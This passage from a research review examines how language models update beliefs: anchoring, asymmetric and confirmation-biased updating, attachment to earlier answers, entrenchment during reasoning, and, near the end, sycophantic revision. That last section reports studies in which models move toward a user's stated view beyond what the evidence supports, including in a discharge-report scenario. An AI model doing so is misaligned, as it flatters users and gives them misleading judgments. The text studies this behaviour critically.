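Huang and colleagues compared several remedies in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The most successful was an instruction to set a standard for the answer and reason about the question before responding. With it, the share of anchored questions fell from 35% to 25% in Llama but stayed at about 40% in Qwen. In both models, anchoring fell only on the two-step questions, while the share of anchored slot-machine questions rose from 29% to 33% in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen. Reasoning may therefore have made the models less likely to treat the comparison number as a hint, without making them better at ignoring a random one.

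The other remedies were less effective. Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations reduced the overall share by one to three percentage points. Telling the model to think carefully, or giving it another turn to improve its answer, slightly increased the share in both models. According to Jhang's review of earlier work, Lou found that step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the hints also failed in stronger GPT models, but Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models.

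Comparisons between reasoning models and other models are hard to interpret, because the models differ in more than reasoning. Kraishan avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off within Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and found no reliable reduction in anchoring as reasoning increased. But the reasoning was short, averaging at most 620 tokens in Claude and 118 in GPT-5.1. Longer reasoning might help more, but DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 typically used well over 1,000 tokens and still showed the bias. Reasoning has produced the best results of the remedies tested, but the gains are inconsistent and no experiment has shown that it removes anchoring.

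Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring decreased on all five questions, but only by about a tenth, and the decrease was not quite statistically significant.

Changing the answer format can reduce anchoring in one model and increase it in another. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. In a pilot with four problems per condition, asking GPT-4o-mini for five estimates on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100 reduced the effect of anchors from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. But when Jhang tried such unusual scales on ordinary probability problems in four other models, the average error rose by 7 to 12 points, far more than the anchoring effect had fallen in the pilot.

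## Asymmetric updating: good news, bad news and confirming evidence

An asymmetric updater changes its estimate more in response to one kind of evidence than to equally strong evidence of the opposite kind. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a new drug working, then reads two trial reports, one with a likelihood ratio of 3 and one with a ratio of 1/3. The reports should cancel, leaving the probability at 0.5. If the model gives good news an evidence weight of 1.5 and bad news a weight of 0.5, it ends at 0.75.

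Extra weight on good news is usually called optimism bias or positivity bias, and extra weight on evidence that agrees with an existing belief is called confirmation bias. The two often coincide, but they differ when a model that gives the drug a low probability of working reads a favourable report, because the good news then contradicts its belief. A model's final estimate can also be too high because its starting estimate was too high, even if it updates correctly. If it gives the drug a 0.75 probability of working before reading anything and weighs both reports correctly, it also ends at 0.75.

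### Learning from slot machines

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude v1.3 on a gambling task from psychology. The model visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each. Every casino had two slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing, with a 25% or 75% chance of winning. The prompt listed all earlier results, and the model chose which machine to play next.

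The researchers assumed that the model keeps a value for each machine and revises it after every play:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the surprise. To allow for asymmetry, they fitted separate learning rates for positive and negative surprises to the model's choices. The average rates were 0.87 for positive surprises and 0.10 for negative ones. With these rates, a machine valued at 25 cents rises to 47 cents after a win, then falls only to 42 cents after the next loss. In the long run, a machine that wins 25% of the time would be valued at about 37 cents per play, though it pays 12.5 cents on average. People show a similar but weaker asymmetry in this task.

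In a second task, the model also saw what the other machine would have paid. It again learned more from positive surprises on the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from negative surprises on the unchosen one. Confirmation bias would produce this reversal, because a loss on the unchosen machine suggests that the model chose well, whereas a general preference for good news would not. A rule with two learning rates, one for results that supported the choice and one for results that opposed it, explained the data better than a rule with four separate rates.

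In a third task, some results came from plays by "someone else". The fitted rates for the model's own plays were 0.35 and 0.08, but a single rate was enough for the other person's plays. This suggests the asymmetry depends on the model having made the choice. The evidence for a single rate is moderate, because the statistical comparison favours simpler rules and gave this one an average probability of 0.77.

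### How an unbiased learner can look biased

Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to earn as much as possible in these tasks. The trained agents did better than both Claude and human players, and their fitted learning rates showed the same patterns. The researchers conclude that asymmetric updating can be rational in this setting. A gambler needs to pick the better machine, not to know exactly what it pays, and exaggerating the difference between two machines makes the gambler less likely to switch after one unlucky result. This reasoning doesn't apply to a forecaster, whose probabilities have to be accurate.

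The asymmetry in the trained agents might instead come from the method of fitting the rates, because training of this kind produces nearly ideal Bayesian learners. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, shows that this can happen. For a machine with *k* wins in *n* plays, the Bayesian estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as for coin tosses. The next result moves that estimate by 1/(*n* + 3) of the surprise. This learning rate is the same for wins and losses, but it falls from 1/3 on the first play to 1/23 after twenty. When Godara fitted the usual constant-rate rule to the choices of simulated Bayesian players, the fitted rates showed both positivity and confirmation bias.

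Suppose machine A has won 15 of 20 rounds and machine B has won 10, so the Bayesian estimates are 0.73 and 0.50. In the next round, A loses and B would have won. The estimates become 0.70 and 0.52, and the player stays with A. A player with a constant learning rate of 0.3 would move from the same starting values to 0.51 and 0.65 and switch to B. A lower constant rate would explain why the Bayesian player stays, but not how quickly they formed a preference early on. The constant-rate rule can fit both facts better if it learns quickly from A's wins and B's losses and slowly from A's losses and B's wins, which is the pattern of confirmation bias.

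Both a real bias and a falling learning rate make players switch less often, so choices in the standard task don't easily distinguish them. Godara also cites a 2018 study by Katahira, which found that a tendency to repeat earlier choices can create the same false signs of bias. This tendency could matter for language models, which often repeat text from their context. It might also explain the results of the third task, since a habit of repeating one's own choices would not apply to machines that someone else played.

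Godara proposes an experiment to separate the two explanations. Suppose both machines win half the time. A Bayesian player's estimates will both approach 0.5, but a biased player will overvalue the favourite. With learning rates of 0.3 for confirming results and 0.1 for contrary ones, for example, the favourite's value would settle around 0.75. The experimenter then teaches the player separately about a new machine that wins 60% of the time, and offers a choice between it and the favourite. The Bayesian player should take the new machine, and the biased player should stay with the favourite. With a language model, the experimenter could also ask for each machine's winning probability, which would help rule out a mere habit of repeating choices.

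Without such a test, the rates of 0.87 and 0.10 are weak evidence that Claude v1.3 weighed good news more heavily. Godara's simulations show that the method can produce a false asymmetry, but they don't show how much of Claude's large gap comes from the method. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, has the same problem because it measures optimism bias as the difference between the two fitted rates.

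### Good and bad news in stated probabilities

When a model states probabilities before and after reading new evidence, researchers don't have to infer learning rates from its choices. Zeng and Zhang (2026) used this method with intensive-care records in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* and found that bad news had a larger effect than good news. They asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Then, in 4,545 cases, they made the patient's breathing measurements better or worse while keeping the model's previous assessment the same.

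| Strength of the change | Average rise after worsening, in points | Average fall after improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 |

Even an ideal updater can produce unequal changes like these, because a low probability has more room to rise than to fall. From 20%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability by 23 points, while evidence with a ratio of 1/3 lowers it by only 12. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room available in its direction. After this correction, bad news still had more effect than good news when the evidence was moderate or strong, but slightly less when the evidence was subtle.

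This correction also introduces an error. In the same example, the rise uses 29% of the available room and the fall uses 62%, so an ideal updater starting at 20% would appear to favour good news. Above 50%, it would appear to favour bad news. The result for patients with the lowest initial risk is therefore the most convincing, because the corrected measure showed the largest effect of bad news there, even though that is where the correction most favours good news. For patients at higher risk, the corrected differences were small and might not reflect a bias. Comparing changes in log-odds would avoid the problem.

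The two kinds of evidence may also differ in strength. Blood oxygen readings cannot exceed 100%, so a large fall from a normal level may reveal more about a patient than any possible rise. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B's estimates rose more easily than they fell, but showing that this is a bias would require knowing the likelihood ratios of the altered measurements.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found the opposite asymmetry in a small test of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding one favourable sentence to a scenario, such as that a founder had ten years of industry experience, raised the estimated chance of success by 13 to 15 points. Adding an unfavourable sentence, such as that the founder had no startup experience, lowered it by 7 to 10 points. Both changes could be correct, because the martingale property requires rarer news to move a belief further. If the model expected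 to read the favourable sentence 38% of the time and the unfavourable one otherwise, a rise of 14 points and a fall of 8.5 would average out to about zero.

The main part of *OptimismBench* measures the probabilities models give before any such evidence arrives. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 scenarios and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. They added the two percentages, subtracted 100, and interpreted a positive score as optimism. Fourteen models had positive scores, up to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative scores of −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the relevant base rate, the models repeated it and the score was zero.

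These scores show that most of the models overestimate whichever outcome the question mentions. The separate averages for GPT-5.4-mini fit this pattern, at about 57% for success and 56% for failure. The scores do not measure optimism, because swapping the estimates for success and failure leaves their sum unchanged. A model that gives 60% to both outcomes scores +20 without favouring either, while one that gives 80% to success and 20% to failure scores zero, however unlikely success really is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 43% for success and 49% for failure, which suggests some caution about success, but judging whether that caution is excessive would require true frequencies for the scenarios.

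### Confirming and contrary facts

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests confirmation bias with defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds by default but new facts can overturn it. For example, a model might be told that red objects are generally cubic and that a kitylu, an invented object, is red. It should then conclude that the kitylu is cubic, but withdraw that conclusion if it is next told that the kitylu is an exception. A program works out the correct answer after every message, and the invented names prevent models from relying on remembered facts.

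The benchmark has two kinds of task. Default reasoning uses chains of general rules with exceptions, and sometimes includes sources of different reliability. Inheritance reasoning uses categories that pass their properties down to subcategories. Sadhu and colleagues looked at the turns after a model answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after an opposing one. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

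Accuracy was significantly different after supporting and opposing facts in 17 of 19 tests, although one of the significant differences was negligible. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap. In default reasoning, it answered correctly after 97% of supporting facts but only 3.5% of opposing ones. The table shows the results for default reasoning, including a version with the questions in a different order:

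| Model | Correct after an opposing fact | Gap, in points | Gap with questions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 93.5 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.7% | 67.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.3% | 66.8 | not tested |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 38.1% | 59.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.9% | 54.8 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 22.4 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.7% | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 86.8% | 8.2 | 10.5 |
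| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 87.3% | 0.8 | not tested |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 96.1% | −0.7 | 25.9 |

These gaps could reflect confirmation bias, but they could also come from a tendency to repeat the previous answer. The correct answer is still "yes" after a supporting fact, but it changes after an opposing one. A model that always repeated its last answer would therefore be correct after every supporting fact and wrong after every opposing one, even though it gave no weight to either. GPT-5.1's results in default reasoning are close to this extreme. In inheritance reasoning it changed its answer much more often and was correct after 71% of opposing facts, so any such tendency depends on the task.

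Yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish inertia from confirmation bias, because confirming evidence never requires the answer to change. As Jhang points out, benchmarks of defeasible reasoning measure only the direction of an update. A better test would measure the model's log-odds and check whether a supporting fact moves them further than an equally strong opposing fact. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared a model's updates with an ideal observer's in one experiment and found that the model gave too much weight to opposing advice, the reverse of confirmation bias.

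The scoring also hides partial updates. Models could answer "unknown", so a model that moved from "yes" to "unknown" when the correct answer was "no" scored the same as one that did not move at all. This may matter for GPT-5-mini, which was usually wrong after opposing facts. When the correct answer had changed by the end, it finished with its initial answer in only 2% of cases.

In default reasoning, models also answered a second question, about whether the latest fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. GPT-5-mini correctly identified 95% of opposing facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct answer about the conclusion itself only 20% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues describe such models as knowing the effect of the evidence without acting on it.

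To check this interpretation, Sadhu and colleagues reversed the two questions for six models. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at recognising opposing facts fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent knowledge came from answering the main question first. For example, Gemma-4-31B had usually just answered "no" correctly, which made "weakened" easy to infer. This cannot explain GPT-5-mini's results, because its main answers were usually wrong. The researchers did not test it in the reversed order. Reversing the questions also made the models less accurate at recognising supporting facts in most cases, so it may have made the task harder overall.

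The accuracy gap stayed about the same or grew in all six models when the order changed. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had no gap in the original order but a 26-point gap in the reversed one, so a model that looks unbiased in one format may be biased in another. Extended reasoning produced the largest reduction, cutting Qwen3-32B's gap in default reasoning from 67 points to less than one.

### Looking for confirming evidence

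An agent that runs its own tests can fail to learn even if it weighs every result correctly. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "numbers that rise by two" may propose 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fits. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, which also allows 8, 10, 12, so the likelihood ratio between the two rules is 1 and the result favours neither. Proposing 1, 2, 5 would have distinguished them, because it fits the real rule but not the guess.

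*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted this task for eleven models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Each model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple, for up to 45 rounds. The researchers calculated the ratio of triples that broke the model's current guess to triples that fitted it. All eleven models tested more triples that fitted their guess, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

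Jhaveri and colleagues distinguish this bias in selecting evidence from a bias in interpreting it. By the martingale property, no choice of test can raise an ideal updater's belief in its guess on average, so an ideal updater that ran only uninformative tests would stay uncertain. An agent that treats each "yes" as support for its particular guess over broader rules is biased in interpreting evidence as well as in selecting it.

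Testing cases that fit the current guess can be useful. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that such tests can refute a guess that is too broad. For example, if the guess is "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "numbers that rise by two", then 1, 2, 5 fits the guess but gets a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad hidden rules, for which testing cases that don't fit the guess is more useful, so their ratio might be a poor measure of bias in tasks with narrow rules.

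Among models that reasoned before answering, prompts to consider opposites or to look for two complementary rules raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Among the other models, considering opposites raised the average slightly, and looking for two rules lowered it slightly. Reasoning itself improved success without making the models test their guesses more severely. In Qwen3-32B, it raised the success rate from 33% to 41%, while the ratio of tests that broke the guess to tests that fitted it fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

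## Attachment to an earlier answer

A model's earlier answers usually stay in its context, so it rereads them whenever it writes something new. Whether they should affect its confidence depends on how it produced them. Suppose a model searched twenty documents and concluded that a bridge opened in 1932, but the documents are no longer in its context. The model should give the conclusion weight because it is based on evidence the model can no longer check. It should also give weight to an answer it reached through a long calculation if it must now reply without repeating the calculation.

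If a model answered immediately and still has the question, its earlier answer gives it no new evidence. It produced that answer from the question, its weights and random sampling. For a given question about when a bridge opened, the model was as likely to answer "1932" whether the true year was 1932 or 1935, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Choice-supportive bias is a rise in the model's confidence that comes only from seeing that it gave the answer.

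### The same answer, shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias with a two-turn task in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model was right about 76% of the time. They measured its confidence from token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy. A second prompt then repeated the first turn, either showing the model's answer or replacing it with "xx". Psychologists can't hide people's earlier answers from them in this way, because people remember what they said.

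The second prompt also introduced an adviser, supposedly another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed, disagreed, or gave an answer that was hidden behind "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could test every question under all 36 combinations of display, advice and accuracy.

Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer unless the adviser disagreed. Part of this difference is not bias, because a model that can't see its first answer may give another one by chance. The confidence ratings are better evidence of attachment. When the adviser's answer was "xx", which gave no new information, Gemma's average confidence in its first answer rose by 21 percentage points if the answer was visible and hardly moved if it was hidden.

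Copying alone does not explain the bias. When the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer about which of two numbers was even with the wrong one, Gemma rejected the error 74.5% of the time. The bias also disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. An ideal updater would give more weight to another model's answer than to its own, since the other answer may reflect information that its own does not.

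### Too much weight on disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's final confidence with that of an ideal observer, which applies Bayes' rule to the model's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.80 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The ideal posterior is

(0.80 × 0.30)/(0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.63

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal after disagreement and 1.10 times as far after agreement. In the example, an update 2.58 times the ideal size lowers the confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, so the model abandons an answer it should have kept. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

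The table shows the average difference between each model's confidence in its first answer and the ideal, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | hidden | 0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| None | shown | 21.0 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Agrees | hidden | 5.1 | 2.7 | −1.5 |
| Agrees | shown | 9.0 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
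| Disagrees | hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Disagrees | shown | 8.6 | 0.7 | −25.0 |

An ideal observer switches answers only if its initial confidence is below the accuracy of the adviser who disagrees with it. Gemma 3 12B's switching points, when its initial answer was hidden, were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96 for advisers who were right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. The clearest sign of overreaction is that it often gave up an answer because an adviser no better than chance disagreed.

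The gap between 2.58 and 1.10 could come from asymmetric updating, but also from underweighting the prior. An updater with a prior weight of 0.65 and an evidence weight of 1.7 would move from 0.80 to 0.37 after disagreement and to 0.91 after agreement. These values match the two ratios, even though the updater gives both kinds of advice the same weight. Underweighting the prior lowers confidence in the first answer in both cases, which increases the drop after disagreement and reduces the rise after agreement. This explanation would fit the low prior weights that Kawada and Kellis measured in other open models. It can't explain the switches after advice from the 50% adviser, because that advice has a log likelihood ratio of zero. Gemma must also have treated the adviser as more accurate than stated.

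### How stubbornness and oversensitivity coexist

The two biases can occur together and offset each other. Seeing its own answer raises the model's confidence, and disagreement lowers it too far. In the example above, the ideal log-odds are 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, a probability of 0.63. A model that adds 1.09 for seeing its own answer and subtracts 1.94 for the disagreement also ends at 0.54, so its final confidence is correct despite two large errors.

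Such a cancellation may explain why Gemma 3 27B was within a point of the ideal when it saw both its answer and a disagreement. Disagreement had the stronger effect on GPT-4o, which changed 83.8% of its visible answers after disagreement, almost as many as the 87.9% it changed when they were hidden. When it received no advice, it changed only 0.7% of visible answers. Whether users find GPT-4o stubborn or easily swayed would therefore depend on whether they object to its answers.

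Kumaran and colleagues fitted separate weights for these influences to Gemma 3 12B's answers on four-option trivia questions. The same weights predicted its confidence on mathematics problems well, so the pattern is not limited to questions about latitudes. Hiding earlier answers would also help test the inertia that Sadhu and colleagues found, since models may repeat an answer because they can see that they gave it.

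### When the adviser shares the model's mistakes

The ideal observer assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's. But the prompt described the adviser as "trained on exactly the same dataset", which suggests that the two would often be wrong together.

Suppose the model is right on 80% of questions and the adviser on 70%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6% of questions. Suppose their shared training raises this to 12%. The model alone is then right on 18% of questions, the adviser alone on 8%, and both on 62%. After a disagreement, the model's confidence in its answer should be 0.18/0.26 = 0.69, compared with 0.63 if errors were independent. After an agreement, it should be 0.62/0.74 = 0.84, compared with 0.90.

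Both kinds of advice should therefore move the model less than the study's benchmark implies. Against these new values, the updates in the example are about 4 times too large after disagreement and 3 times too large after agreement. Accounting for shared errors strengthens the finding that models overreact to disagreement, but it weakens both the finding that they weigh agreement about correctly and the claim of a strong asymmetry.

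### Evidence from other models

The other two models in the study are less informative. OpenAI's o1-preview changed its answer 18.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 42.6% of the time when it was hidden, but the researchers had no access to its token probabilities and used only 150 questions per condition. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model changed its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement, so it could not use the advice.

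*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested newer models without an adviser. The researchers presented each option of a multiple-choice question as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Across six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. In GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points.

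Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged 135 to 243% when the answers came from the user and 198 to 315% when they seemed to come from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat an answer that seems to be their own as one they had good reason to give. That is reasonable in ordinary use but not here, because the researchers had planted the answers and most were wrong.

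*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models also committed to a planted moral position far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgment. This effect was large in older models and much weaker in newer ones, so the bias may be shrinking, but the GPT-5.2 results suggest that it has not disappeared.

An earlier answer can also influence the answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a "Yes" or "No" to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" in a model's previous turn, then measured how the model answered another question about chess. The inserted answer shifted the second answer in 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, removing one pattern of internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect.

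Whether that shift is a bias depends on the prompt. In the main prompt, Armstrong asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. The first answer is then evidence about which adult the model is playing, so it should affect the second. Armstrong also used an ordinary assistant prompt, for which this justification is much weaker.

### Entrenchment during reasoning

Before stating any answer, a model can also reason towards the side it already favours. Belief entrenchment is movement towards that side that is predictable from the starting belief. He et al. measure it with the Martingale Score, the slope from regressing the change in belief on the starting belief. An ideal updater has a slope of zero. If the slope is 0.10 per step, beliefs that start at 0.3 and 0.7, which are 0.40 apart, will on average be 0.44 apart after one step and 0.64 apart after five.

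The tests used GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

Slopes were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt. They averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. DeepSeek R1 showed the least entrenchment. Telling models to consider that they might be wrong made almost no difference, with an average slope of 0.072 compared with 0.075 without it.

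A positive slope can be legitimate if the starting beliefs were too cautious, since good reasoning should then make the model more confident. Accuracy helps to separate such corrections from bias, because larger slopes should go with better accuracy if the models are mainly correcting excessive caution. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On forecasts, a slope near zero went with a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 went with a score worse than 0.25.

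He and colleagues controlled for model and prompt, but this link is still a correlation between setups, so something else may have caused both the entrenchment and the poor forecasts. They found no such link for paper decisions, and suggest that acceptance decisions are noisy. All three negative slopes also came from paper decisions, under a prompt that ordered the model to argue only for its existing belief, even though that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment.

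### How measurement errors affect the slope

Random error in the starting belief pushes the slope down. If errors in successive ratings are independent, an ideal updater will have a measured slope of

−(error variance)/(variance of true starting beliefs + error variance)

With a standard deviation of 0.25 for the true beliefs and 0.10 for the errors, this is −0.01/0.0725 = −0.14. Independent errors would therefore hide entrenchment and can't explain positive slopes. The actual errors were probably not independent, since GPT-4o rated all the steps of an argument in one response. An error that stays the same from step to step cancels out of the change, so it has little effect on the slope.

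Hindsight is a more serious problem. GPT-4o received the whole argument at once, with an instruction to base each rating only on the steps up to that point. If the conclusion affected its first rating, that rating would already be shifted in the direction of the coming change. Suppose the first rating includes 30% of that change, and true changes have a standard deviation of 0.15. With the same spread of starting beliefs, an ideal updater would then appear to have a slope of about +0.07, similar to many of the reported ones. This false slope would be much smaller if single steps changed beliefs only slightly.

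GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of two people and three other models, so they are not arbitrary. But the other raters had the same task and could have made the same error. Rating each step in a separate chat, with the later steps removed, would prevent this error.

### When the reasoning follows the answer

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) examined whether a model's initial belief influences which reasons it writes and how much it relies on them when it answers. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B on multiple-choice questions. They defined a model's initial belief as the probabilities it gave the options without reasoning, and counted the belief as strong if the model put most of its probability on a few options.

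When Mistral-7B started with a strong belief about a common-sense question, it wrote shorter explanations that gave fewer reasons against the other options and more often supported its initial answer. The quality of the explanation also had less influence on its final answer. Reasoning slightly lowered its accuracy on these questions, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems, where Wan and colleagues expect prior beliefs to matter less.

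Each model also received explanations written by another model. The test used only cases in which the explanation seemed sufficient but contradicted the receiving model's initial answer. OLMo2-7B adopted the answer in Mistral-7B's explanations 78% of the time when its own belief was weak and 50% when it was strong. Mistral-7B adopted the answer in OLMo2-7B's explanations 83% and 51% of the time, respectively.

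An ideal updater would show a similar difference. Suppose an explanation favours the other answer with a likelihood ratio of 6. A reader who gave that answer a probability of 0.40 should raise it to 0.80 and switch, while one who gave it 0.05 should raise it only to 0.24 and stay. A confident model's resistance is a bias only if its confidence was unjustified or it updated less than the evidence required, and the experiment measured neither against a known likelihood ratio.

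The one-sided explanations are more worrying because, if a model writes mostly reasons for the answer it already favours and then treats them as new evidence, it counts its initial belief twice. The results fit this account but do not prove it, since a model that is confident in an answer may also have better reasons for it. These small models also reasoned only once before answering. Models trained to check and revise their reasoning may be less affected, which would fit DeepSeek R1's lower entrenchment.

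## Sycophantic revision: when a user's opinion counts for too much

A model that favours its own earlier answer may still abandon it when a user objects. Whether this change is justified depends on how much evidence the objection provides about the question. Sycophantic revision means moving further towards a user's view than the user's evidence supports. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, likewise judge an update by the support available at the time, because a model can't look up whether its new answer is true.

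Suppose a model gives its answer about a drug dose a probability of 0.80, and a hospital pharmacist prefers the only other plausible answer. If pharmacists are right about such doses 95% of the time, the odds of the pharmacist's answer rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, a probability of 0.83. The model should therefore switch, and switching is not sycophantic even if the pharmacist turns out to be wrong.

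Now suppose the user is a novice guessing between the two doses. The guess has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the model should stay at 0.80. If it switches, that is sycophantic revision, even if the guess was correct and the model's accuracy improved.

A bare "Are you sure?" contains no reason and no alternative answer, but users probably ask it more often after wrong answers. If they ask it after 30% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, the likelihood ratio is 2 against the answer. A model that was 90% confident should fall to 82% and keep its answer. The question is also a request to check, and a model that reworks the problem has good reason to change its answer if it finds a mistake, but if it changes without finding one, it has given the question too much weight.

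Early studies mostly counted changed answers. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that they also found that human raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's views. In the FlipFlop experiment, also from 2023, Laban and colleagues found that models became less accurate when their answers were challenged. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, although models went from right to wrong in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how many of the changes were larger than the evidence justified.

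### How far current models follow a user's stance

Researchers can isolate the excess weight a model gives to a user's opinion by varying the user's attitude without adding evidence. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) had two models write 32 prompts, some sceptical and some credulous, about each of 349 factual claims, and discarded prompts that contained new evidence. The same two models estimated the probability that each prompt and each response expressed. The Pander Score is the slope of the response's log-odds on the prompt's log-odds, multiplied by 100. With a score of 28, a rise in the user's apparent probability from 0.2 to 0.8 might raise the model's from 0.40 to 0.60.

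The table shows six of the leading models in August 2026:

| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

The last column covers requests that take the claim for granted. For example, a doctor might state that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and ask for a report supporting discharge. All 18 models in the study followed the user's stance more closely in these tasks than in conversation. A model may express more confidence in such a report than it would if asked directly, so these scores are better evidence of what users read than of the models' own confidence in the claim.

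A score of zero is ideal only if the user's attitude carries no information. Botas and colleagues therefore chose claims about which users were unlikely to know anything the models didn't. The scores also depend on the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Fable 5's score of 1 may therefore be the average of a positive score on one set and a negative score on the other.

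### Comparing the update with a Bayesian one

*BASIL* separates the effect of stating an opinion from the effect of attributing it to the user. The researchers first ask a model how probable an outcome is, then how probable it is given new evidence (the posterior). They also ask how probable the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior implied by these likelihoods and the initial probability. Finally, they ask for the posterior in two more versions of the prompt, one stating that a named person believes the outcome will occur and one stating that the user does.

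The questions concern how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether behaviour is acceptable in a particular country. Only some of them have a correct answer, but the method doesn't need one. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds when the models stated a single probability:

| Model | Shift after a named person's opinion | Further shift if the opinion is the user's |
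|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
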